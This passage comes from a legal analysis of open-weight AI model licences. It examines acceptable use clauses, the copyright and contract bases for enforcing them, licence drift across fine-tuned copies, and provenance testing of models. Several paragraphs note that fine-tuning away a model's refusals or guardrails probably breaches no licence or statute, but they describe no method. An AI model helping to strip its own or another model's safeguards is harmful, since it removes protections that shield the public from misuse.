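None of the texts requires a person to supervise an agent. Cohere's and TII's clauses would apply only if the agent did something they already forbid, such as breaking a law. TII's licence makes users responsible for "all persons using the Work" on their behalf, but an agent isn't a person. LG's duty to take reasonable measures against "misuse or abuse" comes closest to requiring supervision, although a careless shop owner may not be misusing the model in the ordinary sense.

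BigScience's 2022 licence partly covers the agent case. It forbids fully automated decisions that create, change or end a binding obligation. This would probably include the refunds, but it would not cover an agent that only deleted files. The gap matters more for recent models, since Mistral AI advertises "best-in-class agentic capabilities" for Medium 3.5 and recommends a setting for agentic work.

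### Vague bans

LG's ban on causing harm covers nearly all harmful uses, but also a good deal of ordinary research. For example, a student might use EXAONE 4.0 to analyse accident reports and publish a paper showing that a car part is unsafe. If the manufacturer then loses sales, that is financial harm to an organisation. The licence expressly allows the student to publish research results, but read literally it also forbids using the model in a way that causes such harm. A researcher who tests whether EXAONE 4.0 will write fake news has a similar problem, because the licence allows testing but forbids generating false information.

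An arbitrator would probably read the clause more narrowly than this. LG can end the licence without a reason, so the vague wording adds little to its power over users. It adds more to their risk, because they must cover LG's losses from third-party claims that arise from their use of the model, including any breach of the licence.

TII's short policy has the same defect on a smaller scale. Its licences allow commercial use, but a pest-control firm that planned its rounds with Falcon 3 would break the rule against harming living beings, and a restaurant critic who used the model to write a harsh review of a chef might break the rule against using it to "disparage" others.

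*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), drawing on work by Klyman, proposes that restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Cohere's bans on phishing and child sexual abuse material easily meet this standard. LG's ban on emotional harm does not, because it is unclear and probably disproportionate.

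Some developers conclude that it is better to have no misuse clauses at all. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models from a Japanese research project, explains that the project chose Apache 2.0 partly because people who intend misuse may ignore the licence, while restrictions can burden responsible users. This is a good argument against LG's wording, but a weaker one against a short, precise list of prohibited uses, which puts almost no burden on honest users.

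### Policies that change after the download

A developer can put its list of forbidden uses in the licence or on a web page, which is easier to update when new harms appear. TII, for example, could add malware or unsupervised agents to its online list, and the change would apply to people who downloaded Falcon 180B in 2023.

So far TII has not used this power to address new risks. The policies it wrote for four licences between September 2023 and December 2024 contain the same four lines. But TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) set no limit on what a later version may contain and do not require TII to notify anyone, so a business that builds a product on Falcon has to keep checking the policy for changes.

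In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, the Hugging Face user wrh00 complained that TII could in effect cancel the licence this way, and speculated that it might bring back the royalty once people depended on the model. A royalty would be hard to add, because the licence itself makes the model free of charge. A ban on certain commercial uses would be easier to add. Cohere, for example, put a commercial rule about synthetic data in its acceptable use policy.

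Cohere's page has a different weakness, the lack of a date or version number. Even if later versions don't bind existing users, someone who downloaded Command R in 2024 may struggle to prove what the original said. Dating each version and including the text in the download would solve this. TII dates its policies but does not always include the text with the weights. In one proposed version of the Falcon 2 11B repository, *ACCEPTABLE_USE_POLICY.txt* contained only a link to a staging site, which developers use to test pages before publishing them.

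### Which clauses serve safety and which serve revenue

Asking who loses when a user breaks a clause helps show whether the clause serves safety or protects revenue. Phishing emails cost their victims money, but only Cohere loses when a company trains a chatbot on Command R's outputs, so Cohere's entry on synthetic data protects revenue even though it appears in a list of harms. By this test, the rest of Cohere's list serves safety, as do LG's clauses on unlawful and ethical use and all four of TII's lines. LG's bans on commercial use and on building competing models protect revenue, as did TII's hosting rule for Falcon 180B.

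Mistral's licences restrict the use of open weights only by revenue or purpose, apart from a few terms that protect the company's name and legal position. For example, users may not present a modified model as an official Mistral product, and they must compensate Mistral AI for losses arising from their use. The compensation requirement may make a cautious company more careful, but its direct effect is to move the cost of harm from the developer to the user.

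The revenue clauses tend to be more precise than the harmful-use clauses. Mistral AI specifies a sum, a currency and the month whose revenue counts. LG's ban on commercial use explicitly covers the model, its derivatives and its outputs, while its bans on unlawful and unethical use mention only the model and its derivatives. TII's licences are an exception because they also forbid using the model's outputs to create works for purposes that conflict with TII's acceptable use policy.

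No clause in these texts clearly forbids removing a model's safeguards, which may well be the first step for someone planning serious misuse. LG bans attempts to bypass "technological protection measures", but lawyers normally use that phrase for locks against copying, and it probably doesn't cover a model's trained refusals. Someone could therefore remove the refusals from Command A or Falcon 3 and publish the result without breaching any clause on harmful use, as long as they followed the sharing terms and did not use the model for harm themselves.

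## Whether copyright or contract law supports the restrictions

A clause against phishing or business use binds a user only if some law supports it. Copyright would be the stronger support because, unlike contract, it also binds people who never agreed to the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue in the *Indiana Law Journal* that developers probably have no copyright in their weights under US law, and that contract law only partly makes up for this. No US court had tested such terms when they wrote, so this is a prediction.

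### Human authorship and function

US copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that for AI-generated material, this means a person must have had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expressive parts. The Office compared someone who types a prompt to a client who instructs a commissioned artist, so a poem that a chatbot writes on request has no human author. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also refused to read "author" as including machines, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*.

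Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data and the method, and then an algorithm sets billions of numbers. An engineer who wants a model to favour one political view collects texts that express it and continues training until the answers shift, without choosing any of the numbers. Henderson and Lemley think this control is at least as indirect as that of someone typing a prompt.

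Weights are also functional, and the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. A developer could answer that object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs, is functional too, yet US courts protect it against literal copying. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

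The later Falcon licences treat weights as if they had a source. TII defines "Object" form as the result of "mechanical transformation or translation" of a source. It gives a trained model as an example and includes training datasets among the possible sources. But a definition in a licence can't create a copyright, and most of a typical training dataset is other people's writing.

The best argument for copyright rests on the human choices made during development. Daily Journal describes an entirely AI-generated image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese". The Copyright Office first refused to register it, then agreed after the applicant showed how much control had gone into placing each piece of the composite. A developer might claim similar control over selecting data, ordering it and discarding failed training runs. But the applicant's choices are visible in the picture, whereas nobody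 can point to the weights that reflect a developer's choice. The claim would be somewhat stronger for a model fine-tuned on examples that the developer's staff wrote.

*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, also argues, with more certainty, that copyright does not cover weights. It treats the exclusion of functional systems as a deliberate policy to keep useful knowledge free, dating back to *Baker v. Selden*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system. The essay also relies on *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a judge held that training a language model on books was a highly transformative use. That case is weaker support than the essay suggests, because the judge was deciding whether Anthropic could copy the books, not whether it owned the resulting model.

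### Training data, databases and software

A developer might instead claim copyright in its collection of training data. US law protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged its contents creatively, and it doesn't protect the facts in the collection. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically, which leaves little room for creativity. Henderson and Lemley argue that even copyright in a creative dataset may not cover the model, because a derivative work must be substantially similar to its original and a model rarely resembles its training data.

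A 1996 European Union directive created a database right, separate from copyright, that the United States lacks. It lets a company that invests substantially in a database stop others from extracting large parts of it, even if nothing about the database is creative. The right could matter to Mistral, which is French. Cohere's licence expressly covers it, allowing users to extract protected contents only for non-commercial purposes.

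However, weights fit the EU Database Directive badly. It defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that investment in finding, checking or presenting data counts, but investment in creating it doesn't. Training creates the weights, so investment in training probably doesn't count. A developer has a better claim to a database right in its training data, but the user of an open-weight model normally never receives that data.

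The inference software is the part of a release most likely to be protected by copyright. Mistral AI's Research License covers source code as well as parameters, so a company that used Mistral's code to run Mistral Large 2 for profit might infringe the code's copyright. The company could avoid this by loading the weights into a different program. Henderson and Lemley think a user could lawfully write a compatible program if a developer tried to prevent such switching.

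Other US statutes don't fill the gap, even against someone who removes a model's safeguards. One prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate it. Another, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A person who fine-tunes Command A until it stops refusing harmful requests has not broken into a computer, since Cohere already gave them the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to call this hacking.

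### Unfair competition in China

A Chinese court has protected a model without relying on copyright or a contract. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against the firm Yiruike. As National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports, the dispute concerned a model that Douyin used to transform images and a similar feature in Yiruike's B612 app. The court refused copyright protection but found a breach of Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the court as holding that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests". According to OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026), the unfair conduct was using the structure and parameters without authorisation.

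An unfair competition claim could reach a company that never accepted a licence, for instance because it got EXAONE weights from a re-upload. It would not work against a teenager who uses a model to harass a classmate, because the teenager is not a competitor. A court might also be less sympathetic to a developer that had published its weights and invited people to use them. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to override unfair competition claims based on copying. Trade secret law is also a poor fit for open weights, since it protects only information that the owner keeps secret.

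### Copies of training works inside the weights

Courts have recently ruled on whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) summarises two of these rulings. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that a model is not an "infringing copy" without proof that it stored a copy of a training work. That case was on appeal in February 2026. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court found that song lyrics were in OpenAI's models because prompts could make the models reproduce them. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) discusses the Munich court's preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case over Suno, a music generator.

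These cases concern the rights of photographers and songwriters. If Mistral Large 2 contained a song, the songwriter might have a claim against people who copied the weights, but Mistral would gain no copyright of its own. Henderson and Lemley consider a developer that writes its own texts, trains a model to memorise them and then claims copyright in the file that holds them. They doubt that a developer would try this in court, partly because it would have to argue that models store copies of their training data, which authors suing AI companies are trying to prove.

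### What each licence can do without copyright

Cohere's licence depends heavily on copyright. Cohere grants only the copyright and similar rights "that apply to Your use", and under section 8(a) the licence doesn't restrict anything that a user could lawfully do without permission. If nobody needs permission to run Command A, the non-commercial limit doesn't restrict running it, and a bank could build its customer chatbot on the model without following the licence.

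The acceptable use policy would probably be unenforceable too, because Cohere's addendum incorporates it into the licence and so brings it under section 8(a). Cohere could reply that the document is also a contract. Its opening lines provide that users accept the terms by exercising the licensed rights, and they set out what each side gives in return. But without copyright there may be no licensed rights to exercise, so running the model might not count as acceptance. Cohere would have a stronger claim if users made a separate promise, for example by ticking a box on a download page to agree to the policy itself.

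The later Falcon licences have a similar weakness. TII grants copyright and patent permission in the style of Apache 2.0 but includes no clause on accepting a contract. The duty to follow the acceptable use policy reads like a promise, though, and a court might find that someone who read it and then used the model had agreed to it. TII also requires distributors to put the same restrictions in their agreements with recipients. That may give the distributor a contract with each recipient, but it doesn't clearly give TII one.

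Mistral's Modified MIT licence, which covers Devstral 2, denies permission to companies above a revenue limit. If copyright does not protect the weights, those companies do not need that permission.

LG's licences and Mistral's Research License are written as contracts. LG Management Development Institute calls its licence a "binding legal agreement", and its bans on certain uses don't mention copyright. Under Mistral AI's licence, users "shall only use" the models, derivatives and outputs for research. These restrictions could bind users who agreed to them even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. LG's claim to own every derivative is harder to defend through contract alone. A laboratory that adapts LG's model into a Korean medical model can promise to treat the result as LG's property, but if nobody can own weights, that promise doesn't bind anyone else.

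### Accepting terms by clicking, downloading or using

US courts tend to favour companies when deciding whether a user has accepted online terms. They enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box, but generally refuse to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a site. In 2025 a federal appeals court placed "sign-in wrap" terms, where a notice beside the button explains that continuing means agreeing, between the two. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they examined and note that US courts treat such terms as contracts. They also cite a study in which only 0.2 per cent of internet users opened the linked terms, so users can be bound by terms they have not read.

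Agreement is harder to establish for open weights, because people can get them without visiting the developer's page. LG Management Development Institute treats downloading, installing, copying or using the model as agreement. Mistral AI explicitly applies its Research License regardless of where the user got the copy. If LG or Mistral shows the terms and requires a click before the download, it has a good case that the user accepted them. But if someone gets a re-uploaded copy without the licence, a clause they have never seen can't create an agreement.

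Neither French nor South Korean law binds people to a licence simply because the document says they are bound. Under the French Civil Code, standard terms bind the other party only if that party knew of them and accepted them. South Korea's statute on standard terms requires a business to make its terms clear and explain the important ones, and a business that fails to do so can't rely on them. It is uncertain how a court or arbitrator would apply these rules to a free download.

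Suppose a doctoral student accepts LG's licence, downloads EXAONE 4.0 and uploads it again without the licence text. A start-up then builds a paid product on that copy. LG has a contract claim against the student, who had to include the agreement when sharing the model, but probably none against the start-up, which never agreed to the licence. If copyright covered the weights, LG could pursue the start-up directly. Henderson and Lemley think this limit makes contract especially weak for open models, which are licensed with the expectation that people will pass them on.

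US courts sometimes let restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software bind its next owner. Henderson and Lemley doubt that restrictions on model outputs would bind later holders, because AI companies attach no contract to the outputs and probably have no property rights in them. The argument is stronger for weights, since licences often accompany the file, but the developer still needs some property right to which the restriction can attach.

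### Copyright preemption

A US user who accepted the terms may still argue that federal copyright law overrides them. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and section 301(a) of the Copyright Act expressly preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. To decide whether a right is equivalent, most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in nature from a copyright claim.

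Weights may have no copyright, but that doesn't help the developer much against preemption. Courts regularly apply section 301(a), the Copyright Act's preemption rule, to uncopyrightable material, because otherwise companies could use contracts to reclaim facts and methods that Congress left free. The Eleventh Circuit once held that ideas are so far outside copyright that the rule doesn't reach them. On that view, contract restrictions on weights would be safer the less the weights resembled a copyrightable work. Henderson and Lemley think the decision contradicts the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

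*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (7th Cir. 1996) is the most helpful precedent for developers. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with terms in the package that forbade commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online. The court enforced the terms even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed the decision, and its facts are close to those of a company that accepts LG's terms and then sells a service built on EXAONE.

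The Second and Sixth Circuits take a stricter view. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius didn't own the songs, so it sued for breach of contract under the site's terms. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the terms restricted the same copying that copyright law already governs.

Conflict preemption is broader and bars state-law claims whose enforcement would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, found the claims preempted for three reasons. X held only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, so it had no right to exclude others from them. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.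 They would also have restricted the use of material, such as user names, that Congress left open to all.

Alsup distinguished X's terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. By the same reasoning, a commercial licence that LG negotiates with a bank would be safer from preemption than the public licence it offers to every downloader. But his ruling is one trial court's decision, and courts that follow *ProCD* have mostly not considered conflict preemption.

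*Shadow Derivatives* proposes that courts look harder at contracts that give one side exclusive control over what a model has learned, without striking them all down. One of its tests is whether the customer could see and value what they were giving up. The essay focuses on hosted services, where the learning stays on the vendor's machines. Someone who downloads Falcon 3 or EXAONE 4.0 receives the whole model and can read the restrictions first, so this test would favour the developer more often than it does in the essay's examples.

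### Which clauses survive

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to fare worst in court. LG renounces rights in EXAONE 4.0's outputs but forbids using them to train competing models, so it is trying to control copying and reuse of material it doesn't claim to own. Genius similarly tried to control copying of lyrics it didn't own. Cohere's rule against generating synthetic data for commercial purposes has the same problem. Naming rules, such as LG's requirement that derivatives' names begin with "EXAONE", may also be vulnerable in the stricter courts because they relate closely to copying.

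Non-commercial terms have a better chance of surviving preemption, because a court may see them as a way of charging businesses, and promises to pay usually escape express preemption. But Henderson and Lemley point out that a company could ask for payment instead, whereas a non-commercial term lets it refuse a competitor at any price. Mistral's Research License is open to this objection, since Mistral may refuse a commercial licence at its sole discretion. TII's abandoned 10 per cent royalty would have been easier to defend as a promise to pay, although TII could also withhold permission.

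Misuse clauses are the restrictions most likely to be enforceable. A ban on impersonation protects people's privacy and reputation, and a ban on malicious code protects public safety, so neither is just a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts should enforce such terms, partly because they don't restrain competition. In their example, a group uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign on social media, and OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to itself, not the copying.

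The exception is a clause against infringing other people's intellectual property, which would let a developer sue a user for breach of contract for infringing a third party's copyright. Henderson and Lemley think such a suit would be similar to the claims that failed for Genius and X. LG's ethical use rules include such a clause.

The table applies this analysis to clauses that a US user has accepted, assuming that copyright does not protect the weights. It includes Cohere's rules on the further assumption that they form a separate contract.

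| Clause | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit | Courts that follow *X Corp.* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training competing models (LG), or on commercial synthetic data (Cohere) | May stand, unless competition law defeats it | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Non-commercial or research-only use (LG; Mistral Research) | Almost certainly stands | Fails if the forbidden use amounts to copying | At risk |
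| Royalty on revenue (TII, May 2023) | Stands | Probably stands | Uncertain |
| Ban on fraud or harassment (LG, Cohere, TII) | Stands | Good chance | Uncertain, though public policy favours it |

### If weights do have copyright

A court might still disagree with Henderson and Lemley about authorship. The developer could then rely on *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, under which a copyright owner can sue for infringement when someone ignores a condition of the licence. Cohere's licence suits this argument because it permits copying and sharing "for NonCommercial purposes only". A start-up that copied Command A to sell a product would be copying without permission, even if it got the file from a re-upload and had never seen the licence.

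Copyright would support misuse clauses much less. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered terms that banned World of Warcraft players from using bots, programs that play the game automatically. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach is connected to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Using a bot didn't meet this test, even though running the game copies it into the computer's memory. Sending phishing emails written with Command A looks similar. Cohere drafted its policy as a condition of the licence, but a US court could still treat the ban on phishing as an ordinary contractual promise.

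Copyright would mainly help enforce the clauses that protect revenue. The clauses against harm would still depend largely on contract, which doesn't bind a fraudster who got the weights from a copy with no licence attached.

### Choice of law and forum

The US doctrines matter less when a licence requires disputes to be resolved outside the US. Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of the AI terms they studied require users to resolve disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. LG and Mistral also require this in their weight licences, but Cohere and TII do not.

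LG Management Development Institute's licence is governed by South Korean law and requires arbitration in Seoul, in English, before one arbitrator under the rules of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board. Section 301(a) displaces rights under the laws of US states, so it would not directly affect a claim under Korean contract law. If LG won, it could ask a US court to enforce the award under the New York Convention, which allows courts to refuse only on narrow grounds, including public policy. However, only someone who agreed to the licence has agreed to arbitrate, so the start-up that downloaded an unlabelled copy could stay out of the Seoul proceedings.

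Mistral AI's Research License is governed by French law and gives the Paris courts exclusive jurisdiction. French courts can strike out non-negotiable terms in a standard contract that create a significant imbalance between the parties, so users could challenge the licence's restrictions on that ground. A Paris judgment is easy to enforce in other EU countries. The United States has no comparable treaty with France, so to enforce a judgment there, Mistral would need to rely on the law of the state where the user has assets.

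Cohere's licence does not specify a governing law or court, so the ordinary rules on cross-border disputes apply. Copyright is territorial, so the effect of section 8(a) could vary with the place of use. If French courts found copyright in Command A and US courts did not, a bank in Lyon would need Cohere's permission to run a chatbot on the model, but a bank in Boston would not. Neither result is certain. Academic work that Henderson and Lemley cite raises similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law.

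The Falcon weight licences don't name a law or court either. The terms for TII's mobile app specify the law and courts of the United Arab Emirates, and they incorporate the published terms that govern the Falcon models. Someone who created an account on the app and separately downloaded Falcon 3 may therefore have agreed to the model's licence through the app, even though the licence contains no acceptance clause. Most people who download the weights have no reason to install the app.

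## Following the weights through copies and fine-tuned versions, and detecting breaches

A developer that has to rely on contract needs to know who has accepted its terms and needs a way to detect breaches. Both become harder with each new copy of the weights.

### From Cohere's download page to someone else's application

Command A is a useful model to follow because people must agree to its licence before they can download it. Anyone can read its page on Hugging Face, but to get the files, visitors must log in and submit a form that commits them to the licence and gives Cohere Labs their contact details. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that developers who use this kind of gate receive each person's username and email address and can ask for more information. Approval is automatic by default, so the form records who asked but doesn't check what they plan to do. Hugging Face's *Organizations*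 suggests gating for organisations that need to track access for licensing reasons.

The form gives Cohere better evidence of a contract than a licence file would, but it leaves gaps. People who submit it agree to the licence as a whole, including section 8(a), under which the licence doesn't restrict uses that need no permission. They make no separate promise to follow the acceptable use policy. Hugging Face also grants access only to individuals, not to organisations. If a bank's engineer downloads Command A and puts it on a shared server, her colleagues can use it without agreeing to anything, and the bank may argue that she had no authority to sign for it. Mistral AI's Research License requires anyone who accepts for an employer to promise that they have the authority to do so, but Cohere's text has no such clause.

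Suppose the engineer uploads Command A to her own public page, without a form. Cohere's licence allows this if her purpose is non-commercial, she keeps the notices and she includes a link to the licence. People who download the model from her page don't click to accept any terms. Under the licence, they are automatically offered the same terms, but if the weights aren't protected by copyright, using the model may not count as accepting them.

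A hobbyist quantizes her copy for cheaper hardware and posts the result with the tag "CC BY-NC 4.0" and no other terms. This keeps the non-commercial term but drops the acceptable use policy that Cohere added to the standard text. A small firm then fine-tunes the hobbyist's version on legal contracts, renames it and labels it Apache 2.0. A programmer who builds an application on the firm's model has accepted an Apache licence that the firm had no right to offer for Cohere's part of the model. She may sell the application in good faith, and her customers see only her terms of service. Only the engineer agreed to terms on Cohere's page.

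Command A's page lists 30 quantized versions and 10 fine-tuned ones. A version normally appears there only if its maker named Command A as the parent, and many makers don't name a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face document no parent at all. Chains as long as the one above are a minority, though Longpre and colleagues attribute 7 per cent of the downloads they studied to models at least two derivations away from an original.

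### How the four licences try to follow the copies

TII relies on distributors to pass on its use restrictions. Anyone who shares a Falcon model or a derivative must give recipients a copy of the licence, and must include the restrictions "as enforceable provisions" in any agreement that governs the model's use or distribution. Fine-tuners may otherwise choose their own terms for their modifications. If everyone complies, a company three steps away from TII has a contract with its own supplier that contains TII's four-line policy. But that supplier may be a student who posted a fine-tuned model for fun and has no reason to sue over a breach. If one distributor leaves the restrictions out, later recipients may never learn of them.

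Mistral AI tries to bind recipients directly instead of relying on distributors. Its Research License applies to any use of the model "regardless of the source You obtained a copy" from, and anyone who uses a derivative supposedly agrees to it. A person who shares the model must pass on the licence text but cannot grant rights, because each recipient gets them directly from Mistral. Fine-tuners may add their own terms, but the limit to research still applies to what they make. Under this wording, a firm that labels its fine-tuned Mistral Large 2 "Apache 2.0" misleads its customers but does not lift that limit. On paper, this is the most complete of the four texts, but it still fails against recipients who never saw it.

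LG requires a copy of its agreement to accompany the model, although its terms on sharing outside an organisation are unclear. LG's naming rule is more useful, because a programmer who sees a name beginning with "EXAONE" can look up the terms even if the licence file is missing. TII's rule on crediting Falcon can help in the same way, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin will ignore both rules.

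Cohere's Creative Commons licence protects later recipients' freedom as well as Cohere's limits, so a person who shares Command A may not add terms or technical locks that restrict what recipients can do under the licence. This rule suits a textbook but is awkward for a model. Putting the files behind a form produces a clear agreement, but a re-uploader whose form added conditions might be in breach. Fine-tuners may license their own contributions differently, provided that their terms don't prevent recipients from complying with Cohere's. An Apache label on a fine-tuned Command A doesn't prevent compliance, so the licence, read literally, may not forbid the label that misled the programmer.

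Cohere's use of the Creative Commons name adds to the confusion. Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* bars anyone who changes the text of a licence from still calling it a Creative Commons licence. It also bars using the name while placing extra restrictions on the work, and mentions download terms as a common place for them. Cohere rewrote the opening lines to mention its acceptable use addendum and made the licence depend on it, but kept "Creative Commons" in the title, which appears to conflict with these rules. Any conflict would concern trademarks and wouldn't by itself invalidate Cohere's terms. But people and software that see "CC BY-NC 4.0" will reasonably assume the standard text, which has no list of forbidden uses, and that is how the hobbyist lost the acceptable use policy.

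Some published copies keep their licence terms. The page for GMODEOS's *EXAONE-4.0-1.2B* names the correct LG licence, but the notice is near the end of a long page that shows no form for accepting the terms. The page recorded 229 downloads in a month. A third-party compressed copy of Falcon 180B Chat includes the full text of TII's (2023) acceptable use policy for the model, so recipients can read the rules without following a link, though only as they stood in September 2023.

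### How often terms survive

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, measured licence drift by comparing the licence labels of models on Hugging Face with those of their parent models. They collected data on 1.86 million models and could make the comparison in 320,065 cases. The licence differed in 15 per cent of these, and the changes mostly went from stricter licences to looser ones. They then ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of change, and 84 per cent of the changes followed that order. CC BY-NC 4.0, the licence that Cohere adapted, tended to change to MIT or to a Creative Commons licence without the non-commercial term.

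Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. The 15 per cent figure probably understates the problem for restrictive licences, because the sample includes many models whose parents were already under Apache or MIT, and keeping those labels places no burden on a developer. In the same study, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's. A rule that appears only on the card, such as Mistral's instruction to users of Medium 3.5 not to violate other people's rights, is therefore easy to lose.

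Far more licence terms are lost when a model goes into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 popular Hugging Face models and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for Python files that mention them. They then checked that the code loads the model and doesn't only mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 entries using 6,999 models, and they compared the models' licences with those of the applications. Only 0.4 per cent of links kept an AI-specific licence, a category that includes licences with use restrictions such as the RAIL family. Non-commercial terms survived in 6.7 per cent of links and permissive ones in 91.9 per cent. They judged that 35.5 per cent of all links from model to application conflicted with the model's licence.

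*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by the same group, reports slightly less bleak results. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences carried over from model to application in 4.2 per cent of cases. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence with use restrictions, and 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped those terms. Another application in the study uses Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which is under the same non-commercial Creative Commons licence that Cohere adapted. The application declares no licence, so a business that picks it up gets no warning of the non-commercial restriction. The two studies' rates for AI-specific licences aren't directly comparable, since the 2026 sample includes only models that declare their training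 data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face.

These figures measure lost licence labels, which aren't always breaches. Many applications contain no weights, and their code downloads a named model from Hugging Face when somebody runs the program. An MIT label on such an application can accurately describe the programmer's own code, and if the model is Command A, the person running the program still has to fill in Cohere's form to get the weights. The label matters more when the application is a website, because its visitors never download the model or see the form. The 35.5 per cent figure also depends on a rule that applications must carry the terms of AI-specific licences. It falls to 3.2 per cent under the European Commission's licence compatibility tool, which is probably too lenient because it has no rules for such licences.

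The studies also cover LG, TII and Mistral less well than Cohere. The 2026 study treats the label "other" as unknown and leaves out chains whose licence names it could not classify, most of them custom or ambiguous. Custom licences such as LG's probably fall largely into these groups. Cohere's models count as non-commercial if their pages use the standard label.

Much of the drift is probably careless rather than deliberate, since developers lose harmless terms at similar rates and gain little by deleting a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models under MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, which require little more than preserving the licence text and the copyright notice. It found that 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the licence text. Even where a model had complete notices, only 5.75 per cent of the applications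 built on it preserved them. Careless developers might comply if told about the terms at the right moment, and *Don't Trust the Label* proposes that Hugging Face and GitHub show warnings when licences conflict. It also advises licensors to back up restrictive licences with gating or contracts, since labels alone do little to pass obligations on.

### First clues

A model on a private server sends nothing back to its developer, so the first sign of a breach usually comes from a person. An employee might complain, a rival might recognise a chatbot's style, or a company might mention the model in a job advertisement. A leaked configuration file, which lists a model's dimensions so that inference software can load it, is a stronger clue. LG's smaller EXAONE 4.0 model has 30 layers and a vocabulary of 102,400 word pieces, so LG would have good reason to investigate if a start-up's "original" Korean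 model had exactly the same numbers.

Matching dimensions don't prove copying. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama, but its makers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir include it in their reference database to check that their tool can tell such models apart. In the past disputes over models' origins that they describe, each investigation depended on someone with the right skills having spare time.

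### Testing a model by asking it questions

If the suspected product answers questions, a tester can compare its behaviour with the original model's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often two models choose the same next word. They give the same random prompts to the supposed parent, the suspect and several unrelated "control" models, avoiding prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way. If the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude that it descends from that parent.

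For example, suppose a start-up's model agreed with Falcon 3 on 60 per cent of the prompts and with no control model on more than 35 per cent. With enough prompts, chance would be an unlikely explanation. On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links, and 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were real. Those models had at most 4 billion weights, whereas Command A has 111 billion. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real link, and models that learned from similar data may agree by coincidence.

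Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether one model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, roughly as a teacher spots copying. They collect questions on which the original model clearly prefers one particular wrong answer, whatever the order of the options. They discard those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, then put the rest to the suspect model. In one illustration with 40 questions, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the original's answer to 39, and a separately trained Qwen model did so for 10.

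Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs of models. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the method identified 87.8 per cent of the related ones. It identified 93.5 per cent in a further test on models running with different prompts and settings, as they would in real products. Building the list of questions requires the original model's internal scores, which anyone with the open weights can compute, so a journalist or a regulator could prepare the test as easily as Cohere could.

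### Comparing published weights

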